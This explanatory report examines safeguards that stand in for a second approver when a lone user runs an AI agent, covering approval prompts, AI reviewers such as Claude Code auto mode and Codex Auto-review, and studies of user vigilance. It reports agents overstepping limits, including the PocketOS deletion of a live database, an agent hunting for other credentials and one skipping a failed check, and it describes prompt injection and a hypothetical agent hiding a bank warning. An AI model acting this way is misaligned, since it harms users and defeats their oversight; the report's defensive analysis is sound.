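# Substitutes for a second approver when one person runs an AI agent

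## What does a second approver do, and who has none?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as paying a bill, sending a message, deleting files or running code, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. An agent can also search a user's files, use login keys and call outside services. Live Science points out in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that when an agent has broad access to live systems, a wrong guess becomes a business disaster. Organisations guard against damaging actions by requiring a second approver, someone other than the person who starts an action, who must consent before it takes effect. Someone who works alone often has nobody to ask. Other safeguards can do part of the second approver's job: the user's own confirmation, a separate AI model that checks each action, a trusted outsider, a delay before execution, limits on amounts, ways to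 undo an action, later review of the records, and customers' rights under consumer and payment law. Judging these safeguards requires knowing what a second approver would have contributed.

The first check most users of agents encounter is the approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows one by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at them. A prompt resembles a second approval because the agent proposes an action and a human consents to it. How closely it resembles one depends on what two-person rules are for.

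### Two-person rules and their substitutes

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person should be able to start, approve and conceal the same transaction. In its glossary entry *SoD*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Software can enforce the rule by barring users from holding two conflicting roles, or by running a check each time somebody acts. NIST's example of such a check is the two-person rule, which lets any authorised user act first but requires a different authorised user to act second.

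Banks offer a version of this rule called dual control, which holds an action until a second authorised person approves it. *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, describes one such system. When a user submits a payment order on the bank's website, the website places it in a queue of pending orders instead of sending it to the bank. A second authorised user must then log in with their own user ID and password and approve the order before it goes out. The customer in that case had declined the setting because one member of staff was often alone in the office.

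The PCI Security Standards Council's definition of *dual control*, written for the payment card industry, refers to two or more separate entities, "usually persons", which leaves some room for the second party to be software. But the council also makes both entities equally responsible for protecting the materials involved, and it is hard to see what that responsibility would mean for a program.

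Auditors have long known that small offices cannot always separate duties. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, tells federal managers to design "alternative control activities" that mitigate the risk where limited personnel or other factors make separation impractical. Such a replacement is usually called a compensating control. NIST's entry for *compensating security control* is stricter than GAO's wording, requiring "equivalent or comparable protection". A lone user can nearly always reduce a risk a little, but comparable protection is much harder to achieve, so a safeguard that meets GAO's wording may fall well short of NIST's.

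The standard examples also assume more people than a lone user has. Cydney Posner's summary for the law firm Cooley covers advice to smaller companies from COSO, a US body that publishes guidance on internal control. Managers can review system reports, check the documents behind selected transactions, and oversee periodic counts of stock and other assets. These checks work best when the manager did not make the entries. In a one-person business, the manager is also the bookkeeper, and an agent may now be doing some of the bookkeeping.

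### The parts of the job

A second approver does several things at once, and a substitute may supply one of them without the others.

Most obviously, a second approver brings fresh judgement. A colleague who has not spent the past hour on a payment may notice that the amount is wrong. NIST's entry *dual authorization* requires at least two authorised persons, each capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure, so the second person must be competent to object. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* lists fewer errors as one of the benefits. How many fewer depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If the person who starts payments and the approver each miss one bad invoice in ten, judging independently, together they miss one in a hundred. If they both miss the same invoices, together they still miss one in ten.

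Separate credentials add a different protection, which works even when nobody is thinking hard. The bank in the Eighth Circuit case recommended dual control because a hacker who had compromised one employee could not send a wire with that employee's login alone. Two colleagues who share a password lose this protection, however carefully each reads.

It also helps if the approver has no stake in the outcome. In the payroll example, whoever prepares a paycheck might gain from inflating it. GAO asks managers to consider separating authority, custody and accounting, which in a small office would mean that one person approves the spending, another holds the money and a third keeps the books. Even an honest person can have a stake, since someone who wants to finish a job by five o'clock has a reason to conclude that the paperwork is in order.

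Waiting for a second approval also gives the person who started an order time to reconsider, and the real supplier time to ring and say that its bank details have not changed. But the delay can do harm. According to the guidance in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a reproduction of a NIST security control, organisations should weigh the risk of requiring two approvals where safety calls for an immediate response.

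A second approver deters fraud, which matters a great deal in companies but probably less when one person runs an agent. The Missouri Office of Administration says that under separated duties, a user who wants to commit fraud has to collude with at least one other user. GAO concedes that collusion limits what the rule can achieve, and NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. A sole owner has little reason to embezzle from the business, so a lone user loses less by going without this deterrent than an employer would.

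Finally, a second approval leaves a record of who agreed to what. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises companies that run agents to log the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and response, the operation and the decision. From this log, someone can later tell whether a person approved an action or the software acted without approval.

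If one person clicks "approve" twice, very little of this remains. Under NIST's two-person rule, the second click does not count, because the second user must differ from the first. Both clicks come from the same login, so a thief who has that login can make both. The person also has the same interest in the outcome at both clicks, and still holds any false belief that an invoice is genuine. A second click can catch a slip, such as an extra zero, and it gives the person time to reconsider if it comes some hours after the first. The record of a second click adds little for an investigator, because it shows only that the same user agreed again.

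An approval prompt does somewhat better than this, because the agent chose the action and the user did not. The user can catch the agent departing from their wishes, for example by choosing the wrong file or recipient, or by deleting something nobody asked it to delete. But the user also wrote the instruction and wants the result, and the agent often works under the user's own login, so the prompt provides no independent check on what the user wants. AWS makes a related distinction in its own tools between confirmation built into an application, which suits cases where the person using the application is also the approver, and longer workflows with separate reviewers. When a reviewer in such a workflow does not respond, AWS suggests notifying a secondary reviewer, escalating to management or falling back on a safe default, which typically means blocking the action, but a lone user has only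 the last of these options.

### Who works without a second person

Typical users without a second approver include a consumer with a shopping agent or a computer-use agent (one that operates a screen, mouse and keyboard much as a person would) and a freelancer whose coding agent can reach a client's systems. A shop owner with a part-time assistant has a second approver only on the days the assistant works.

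Official counts cover only the businesses. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, puts the number of American small businesses at 36.2 million. Of these, 29.8 million, or 82.3%, had no employees in 2022, up from 15.4 million in 1997. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026) defines nonemployer firms as those with no paid employees except the owner or owners. Its examples include online sellers, tax preparers, freelance writers and independent truck drivers. Some of these firms have more than one owner, so two people could check each other, but 86.7% are sole proprietorships, which comes to roughly 26 million businesses with one proprietor. In the United Kingdom, 4.3 million of 5.7 million businesses employed nobody besides their owners at the start of 2025, according to official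 figures in SME Web's *Total number of UK businesses rises, driven by increase in sole traders*. A year earlier, the UK government's *Backing your business* put the number at 4.1 million.

Very small firms also use AI, at a slightly higher rate than businesses overall. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, 8.2% of US businesses with fewer than five employees used AI between September 2024 and August 2025, compared with 7.6% of all businesses and 11.4% of those with more than 250 employees. These figures cover AI in general, so they don't show how many businesses use agents.

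People in this position have already lost work to agents. A law professor lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes to an agent asked to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. News stories are a poor guide to how often this happens, because agents that complete their tasks correctly rarely make the news.

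### Four sources of harm

Safeguards that stop one kind of bad action can be useless against another, so it helps to separate the four causes: the agent oversteps, it misunderstands, someone manipulates it, or the user is mistaken or deceived.

An agent oversteps when it pursues the user's goal by means the user never authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the copies on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for another credential that would work.

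Misunderstanding is a mistake about the facts, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or assuming that a branch is the agent's own. The two causes can combine, as they did in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* relays the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem on its own initiative and sent Railway, the company's cloud provider, a single command that deleted the live database and its backups. When Crane questioned the agent, its reply was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own past action is weak evidence about the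 cause, though this one fits what happened. Railway later recovered the data, but Live Science reported that in the meantime PocketOS's customers lost reservations and some could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars.

Manipulation requires an outside attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or other material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password because the agent is already logged in. For a lone user, this is close to the stolen bank login that dual control is meant to prevent.

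Anthropic lists four causes: overstepping, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. The company wrote that it did not see the last cause in practice. To the user, a misaligned model's action would look like any other action the agent took without authority, so it can count as overstepping here.

Anthropic's list leaves out the user. An owner may misread an invoice, or a caller posing as the bank may talk the owner into moving money to a "safe" account. Tricking someone into sending a payment themselves is called authorised push payment fraud, and a deceived owner can just as well tell an agent to send the money. The agent then does what its user wants, so any safeguard that compares the action with the user's instructions will find a match, and so will the user if asked to confirm. A colleague with a different view of the facts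 is hardest to replace in such cases.

### Keeping the safeguard out of the agent's reach

Every substitute must be a safeguard that the agent cannot change, respond in place of, or hide alerts from. GAO applies the same principle to people when it asks managers to keep any one individual from controlling all the critical stages of a process. An agent with free access to a user's laptop, accounts and email can end up controlling every critical stage without anyone deciding that it should.

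Written instructions to the agent fail this test. The PocketOS agent had instructions, and it told Crane that it had "violated every principle I was given". A check that the agent can switch off also fails. In one case in Anthropic's log, an agent's command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent then reran the command with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic's automated reviewer therefore has rules to block an agent from disabling logs or editing its own permission settings. The reviewer also never sees the agent's messages, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

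In one AWS design for human approval, the workflow stops while a separate application asks the reviewer to decide, then reports the answer using credentials that the application holds. AWS also warns against letting a language model decide which actions are risky enough to need approval if that model reads the same untrusted content that informed the request, because an attacker could use that content to make the model rate a dangerous action as harmless. Fixed rules should ultimately determine which actions need approval.

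Alerts are the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose a shop owner lets an agent manage the business inbox and archive routine notices. The owner's bank emails a warning whenever a payment goes to a new payee, and holds the money until evening. One morning, a message that looks like a supplier's invoice arrives with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sets up a payment. The agent then archives the bank's warning, so the owner doesn't see it before the bank releases the money. If the bank emails its confirmation codes to the same inbox, the agent can supply those too. A text message to the owner's phone would have reached the owner, unless the phone copies its messages to the computer the agent is using.

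## How well does a lone user check the agent's actions?

Even when the agent cannot answer an approval prompt for itself, the prompt works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest direct test of whether users do. Only about one in seven people refused a clearly dangerous command that came up in the middle of a coding session.

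### The experiment with 1,053 testers

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

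Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not account for the whole drop. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor timed the swap, and testers who click quickly probably reach their fiftieth prompt more often than those who read the prompts.

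The AI reviewer let 116 commands through, and the testers caught 6 of them. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers would have caught about 16. The commands that the reviewer let through seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, so having a human click through prompts as a second check after this reviewer would add little.

The 13.6% could be much higher for someone working alone on their own business. Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, and a freelancer who sees a command to delete a client's files has much more reason to stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82.2% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers knew about the evaluation, which ought to have made them more careful than they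 would be at home.

The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, whereas an agent that oversteps usually does something that looks like a sensible next step. People would probably catch fewer of those actions. The AI reviewer might also do worse, since a command inserted from outside has no connection to the user's request and should be easy to flag. The experiment scored only dangerous commands, so its main comparison doesn't penalize blocking harmless ones.

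Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that contains the AI reviewer. It used the study to justify making that reviewer the default, in place of prompts, for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The software developer Simon Willison accepted the main point. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real", but noted that the AI reviewer would still have missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

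Anthropic also studied real work, which avoids the experiment's artificial setting. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. Users had chosen their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who uses which mode, and a model graded the harm. The result is consistent with the experiment but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

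### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in the year. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they check, because most commands are harmless and a perfect checker would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%, in a snapshot of internal use at OpenAI.

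Users' settings are stronger evidence of weak checking, because they show that many users have chosen not to see some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

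*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, about a third of them freelance or independent. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully read most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident, or of a worrying practice, were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who had not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

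In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The Anthropic experiment gives some reason to doubt the 47.7% figure, since people who click through a dangerous command may think they read it.

The evidence so far concerns programmers. The best evidence on ordinary consumers is Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through one day of email, travel and shopping, and 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, far better than the testers in Anthropic's study. They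 let through 35% of requests to buy $12 travel insurance, to delete an old work timesheet permanently and to read private messages. They did worst on a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved, though many people might not mind such a call. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Several things could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and there were only 18, too few to tire participants much. Her participants risked no real money, so her result doesn't predict how a shop owner would behave. But it suggests that people without technical training can judge everyday actions fairly well when they understand the question.

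Users can't reliably tell when they have judged badly. Yan's participants reported high control under every design she tested, including the one that blocked least. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the work was correct at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether they had caught a defect. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught it and 5.8 when they missed it.

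In the same experiment, participants' vigilance seemed to fade quickly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the participants were checking finished code rather than approving actions in advance. Still, a lone user whose agent gets nearly everything right will usually be checking work that follows a correct task.

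### Asking about plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of individual permission prompts. The 39% rate shows that people read plans and push back on them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

A plan should be relatively easy for a user to check because it arrives once, in ordinary language, before the user has lost track of the work. It also concerns what the user wants done, which the user knows better than anyone. Developers' reasons for interrupting agents are consistent with this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, 51% because it had changed more than they asked, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Salerno and colleagues also cite an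 experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, when an early mistake may already have spread through the work.

But a plan covers only what the agent expects to do. No plan would have mentioned deleting PocketOS's database. So the user needs a second approval prompt when the agent departs from the plan or is about to do something that could cause serious damage. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice fits the 13.6% figure only if such reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously.

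Asking a user fewer questions may not by itself make the answers better. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 because a model had already approved the routine actions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than people who saw everything. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked 40% of the overreach. Yan cannot say why they approved so much, and a session of 18 actions is too short to show the benefit of sparing people hundreds of prompts.

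### What the prompt shows

Some prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. Uninformative prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a Python script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

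Previewing an action's effect should help users check it, and some evidence suggests that it does. Many coding tools can display a diff, a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after a change. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply both inspect diffs and review risky actions closely, but few other reviewing habits showed such a link.

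Stronger evidence for asking a specific question comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a medicine before a patient receives it. *Independent Double Checks*, from the US non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices, cites a simulation in which nurses using a general checklist caught 15% of cases where the medicine was about to go to the wrong patient. When the checklist included a step to verify the patient's identifiers, they caught 80%. The equivalent for a payment would be asking the user to compare the account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice, instead of asking whether the payment looks right.

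The wording of an approval prompt can also bias the user's check. Pharmacy Times (2003) warns that asking a colleague to "check this prescription for 10 mg of Zyrtec" leads the checker to expect that dose, and recommends that two people calculate separately and then compare. A prompt that reads "Pay £1,840 to Harris Ltd?" has the same flaw. If the prompt left the amount blank, the user would have to type it from the invoice, and a mismatch with the agent's figure would stop the payment. This idea is extrapolated from medicine to agents' payments. It would catch an agent's misreading of an invoice but not a forged invoice, because the user would copy the same wrong figure.

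Some users watch the agent work instead of waiting for prompts. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. However, they also focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between reading the agent's plan and watching its live actions, and often missed actions as the screen changed.

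### Checking again after a break

A lone user might be able to act as the second checker by reviewing the agent's actions later, an approach also recommended to pharmacists who work alone. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost half of community pharmacists admit to self-checking their own dispensing*, the UK regulator advises them to take "a short mental break" between assembling a prescription and making the final check, so that they do not carry a mistaken impression from one to the other. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* also suggests that lone workers can make their own second check by separating the two checks, although its definition of an independent second check requires two people who do not know each other's results.

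The evidence that pausing before checking one's own work reduces errors is encouraging but thin. *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (Pharmacy Times, 2002) summarises research by the psychologist Tony Grasha, in which errors fell by 21% when pharmacists periodically checked their own work. The pharmacists caught fewer mistakes the longer they had worked on the task continuously. The article's inference from this decline, that a short break or a change of task makes the check more effective, is reasonable, but the 21% figure is for self-checking in general.

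A second person usually catches more errors than someone checking their own work. In simulations with planted errors, independent double checks in pharmacies caught 93% to 97% of them, and participants were significantly better at finding other people's mistakes than their own. Performance varies a good deal with the task. In a simulation of sepsis care that ISMP cites, double checks caught only 33% of dosing errors, while single checks caught 9%. When nobody else is available, ISMP considers self-checks made hours or days later valuable. ISMP Canada also accepts trained self-checking in that situation, but warns that it carries more bias.

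When the agent picks the wrong file, the user is checking a mistake they didn't make, so careful attention matters more than a break. A break is more useful for catching the user's own mistakes, such as an instruction to pay an invoice that was settled last week. The user can have the agent prepare payments during the day and approve them all the next morning, with a fixed hold to prevent them from approving any sooner.

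ISMP also distinguishes errors that start in one person's head, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a confusing label. A second check is less likely to catch an error of the second kind because its cause is still there. A convincing fake invoice is one such cause, and it will look just as convincing after a night's sleep. The break helps against deception only if the user learns something new during it, for example by calling the supplier on a number from an old letter.

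### The cost of asking

Approval prompts take time and interrupt the user's work. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Yan's participants took 142 seconds to decide on 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. At that pace, 720 prompts would take roughly an hour and a half, not counting the time needed to resume the interrupted work.

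The agent also stops whenever its user is away or asleep, which rules out many long tasks. Users sometimes refuse actions they need. In Yan's experiment, users who had to approve every action completed 94.1% of the required actions and turned down the rest, about one in seventeen.

People respond to this burden by removing the safeguard. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switch to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they do not understand. ISMP takes a similar view of medicines and advises hospitals to place a few double checks at the most vulnerable points, because too many work less well. A lone user who must approve every harmless web request may end up turning off the prompt that would have appeared before a deletion.

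## How does a separate AI reviewer decide?

Some companies that make coding agents now offer an AI reviewer for users who are tired of approval prompts. The reviewer is a separate model, or a separate call to the same model, that allows or blocks the agent's proposed action before it runs. The feature is called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both check whether an action is dangerous and, if it is, whether the user asked for it.

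Auto mode went from a preview to the default setting within months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it for team subscribers on 24 March, and Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. In August Anthropic made it the default on individual and team plans, and later extended the default to every plan for sessions started in a terminal or the VS Code editor. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. It therefore now reaches many people who have never written a program, but the test results Anthropic published with the August change come only from Claude Code.

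OpenAI has been more cautious about defaults. Codex sends approval requests to the user unless the user chooses the AI reviewer. OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language guide to its desktop app, recommends starting with ordinary approval prompts for most tasks. To use automatic review, the user must enable it in the settings and then select it.

### Which actions reach the reviewer

Most of what a coding agent does never reaches auto mode's reviewer. Anthropic applies its checks in a fixed order, and the first one that fits decides the outcome. The user's own rules come first. A freelancer who has asked for a prompt before any command beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared server, still gets that prompt in auto mode. Next, the software allows read-only actions and most edits to files inside the project folder. The reviewer gets nearly everything else, including most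 shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests and calls to outside services.

A user's rule can therefore keep a dangerous command from reaching the reviewer. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as permission to run anything through Python. Narrow rules stay in force, and Anthropic warns that they can still let a command with a destructive option run without review. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, which makes the agent wait more often.

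The software refers the most destructive deletions to the user instead. If it recognises a command that would delete the user's home folder, the whole disk or the project folder, it shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. This suits someone who works alone, because they may leave the agent running overnight and their silence isn't consent. The check misses some of these commands, which then get no special treatment.

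### A quick check and a slower one

The agent waits while the reviewer decides, so the reviewer needs to be fast. In the design Anthropic described in March, a model first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.

Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real actions by agents that its own staff were using. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. The slower check also released some dangerous actions that the quick one had caught, so the design gives up a little safety to avoid many needless blocks. It takes less computation than two full reviews because most actions pass the quick check and skip the slower one, which can reuse most of the quick check's computation.

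### What the reviewer can see

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's commands and a file of standing instructions the user can write for the project. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The reviewer sees the agent uploading passwords without being asked to by the user, which is enough reason to block the upload even though the reviewer never reads the file. A separate scanner checks incoming text for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent, so an attacker has to get past the scanner, the agent and the reviewer.

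Anthropic also tested the reviewer with more and with less material. The reviewer did worse on cases of overstepping when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less room to frame its own conduct. When the reviewer saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested, because it needs the user's messages to recognise consent.

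If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, this restricted view prevents the reviewer from checking whether the agent looked up that job ID or invented it. Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code runs, Claude Code checks whether any exist and gives the reviewer the result without involving the agent.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer sees a compact record that typically includes the agent's visible updates and relevant results from its commands, but not its private reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, but rarely does. The record can let it confirm, for example, that job abc123 belongs to the user, but also exposes it to whatever the agent or a malicious web page has written there.

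Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer can open files, so it can read a script before deciding whether the agent may run it instead of judging from the command alone. Auto mode's reviewer sees the agent's actions, so it can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session. It would presumably know much less about a script that was already in the folder.

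### Whether the user's words cover the action

Anthropic sets out auto mode's rules in four levels. The first prohibits some actions absolutely. The second blocks other actions by default. The third exempts routine work that would otherwise match a default block. The fourth lets a sufficiently specific instruction from the user override any remaining default block.

The request to "clean up old branches" shows how these levels work together. Under the current rules, the agent's attempt to delete branches from the shared server would go roughly as follows.

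1. The agent lists the branches. This changes nothing, so it needs no review.
2. The agent issues a command to delete every branch on the server whose name fits a pattern. No rule of the user's covers the command, and it is neither read-only nor a file edit, so it goes to the reviewer.
3. The reviewer looks for an absolute prohibition. The main one built into auto mode concerns sending private data to outsiders, which isn't happening here.
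4. It then looks at the blocks that a user can lift. One covers deleting things that the agent did not create in this session and that the user did not name. The old branches fit that description.
5. It looks for an exception. The agent may delete jobs that it started itself earlier in the session, but these branches were there before it began.
6. Only the user's message could now authorise the command. "Clean up" may well mean "delete", but the message names no branch and doesn't mention the server. The reviewer blocks the command.

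Anthropic reaches the same result for this incident, partly because the deletion was irreversible.

If the user does want the branches deleted from the server, a reply that names them and says to delete them should clear the block. Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but "you can force-push" doesn't, because it doesn't say which branch. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

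Users don't have to be as precise when forbidding an action as when allowing one. If a user writes "don't push" or "wait until I review", the reviewer blocks matching actions that it would normally allow. The agent cannot lift the restriction by deciding that the user's condition has been met. But the reviewer finds the restriction by rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code condenses long conversations to save space, so the user's message can be lost. A firm guarantee requires a fixed rule.

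The reviewer most often goes wrong when judging consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated a loosely related remark as permission. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push.

Because specific instructions override most blocks, the reviewer offers little protection against a user's own mistakes. A freelancer who names the wrong branch will probably lose it, since the command matches the instruction. Specific instructions don't override the absolute prohibitions, however. If the reviewer blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, Anthropic requires the user to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That requirement might slow down an owner whom a fraudster has talked into sending out client files, which is closer to what a second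 approver provides, although the owner could get around it in a moment.

### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks an action, it doesn't normally interrupt the user. The agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule it broke, and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the restriction. Anthropic describes an internal case in which the agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next.

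If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. Users can also open a list of recent blocks and let the agent retry one.

These limits have less effect on unattended runs. In March, Anthropic said an unattended run would end when it reached either limit. The current version still blocks the action but lets the agent continue. This keeps a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also lets a determined or hijacked agent keep trying.

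An AI reviewer can also fail to answer, for instance because of a network fault. If Claude Code gets no verdict from Anthropic's servers, it refuses the action. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the data company's agent, CoCo, instead shows the normal approval prompt if its reviewer fails or takes too long. In either case, the action doesn't run while the user is asleep.

An agent can also hand parts of a job to other agents. A reviewer that saw only the helper agent could mistake the task it was given for an instruction from the user. Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the helper starts, when it can still check whether the user asked for it. It then reviews the helper's actions in the usual way and checks the helper's work again at the end. If it finds a problem at that point, it only adds a warning to the helper's report, because the actions have already happened.

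### Review at the edge of a sandbox

Codex requires review when an action would go outside the agent's sandbox. The sandbox normally lets the agent read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but not access the internet. These limits apply whatever the agent is trying to do. To go beyond them, the agent must ask for approval, and Auto-review sends the request to a separate agent instead of the user. Such requests include reaching a blocked website, editing files elsewhere on the computer and using connected apps that require approval.

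One reason to separate the reviewer from the main agent, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that the main agent's job is to finish the task, so it has an incentive to treat a restriction as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. In OpenAI's own use, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones that the user has authorised clearly enough (OpenAI, 2026).

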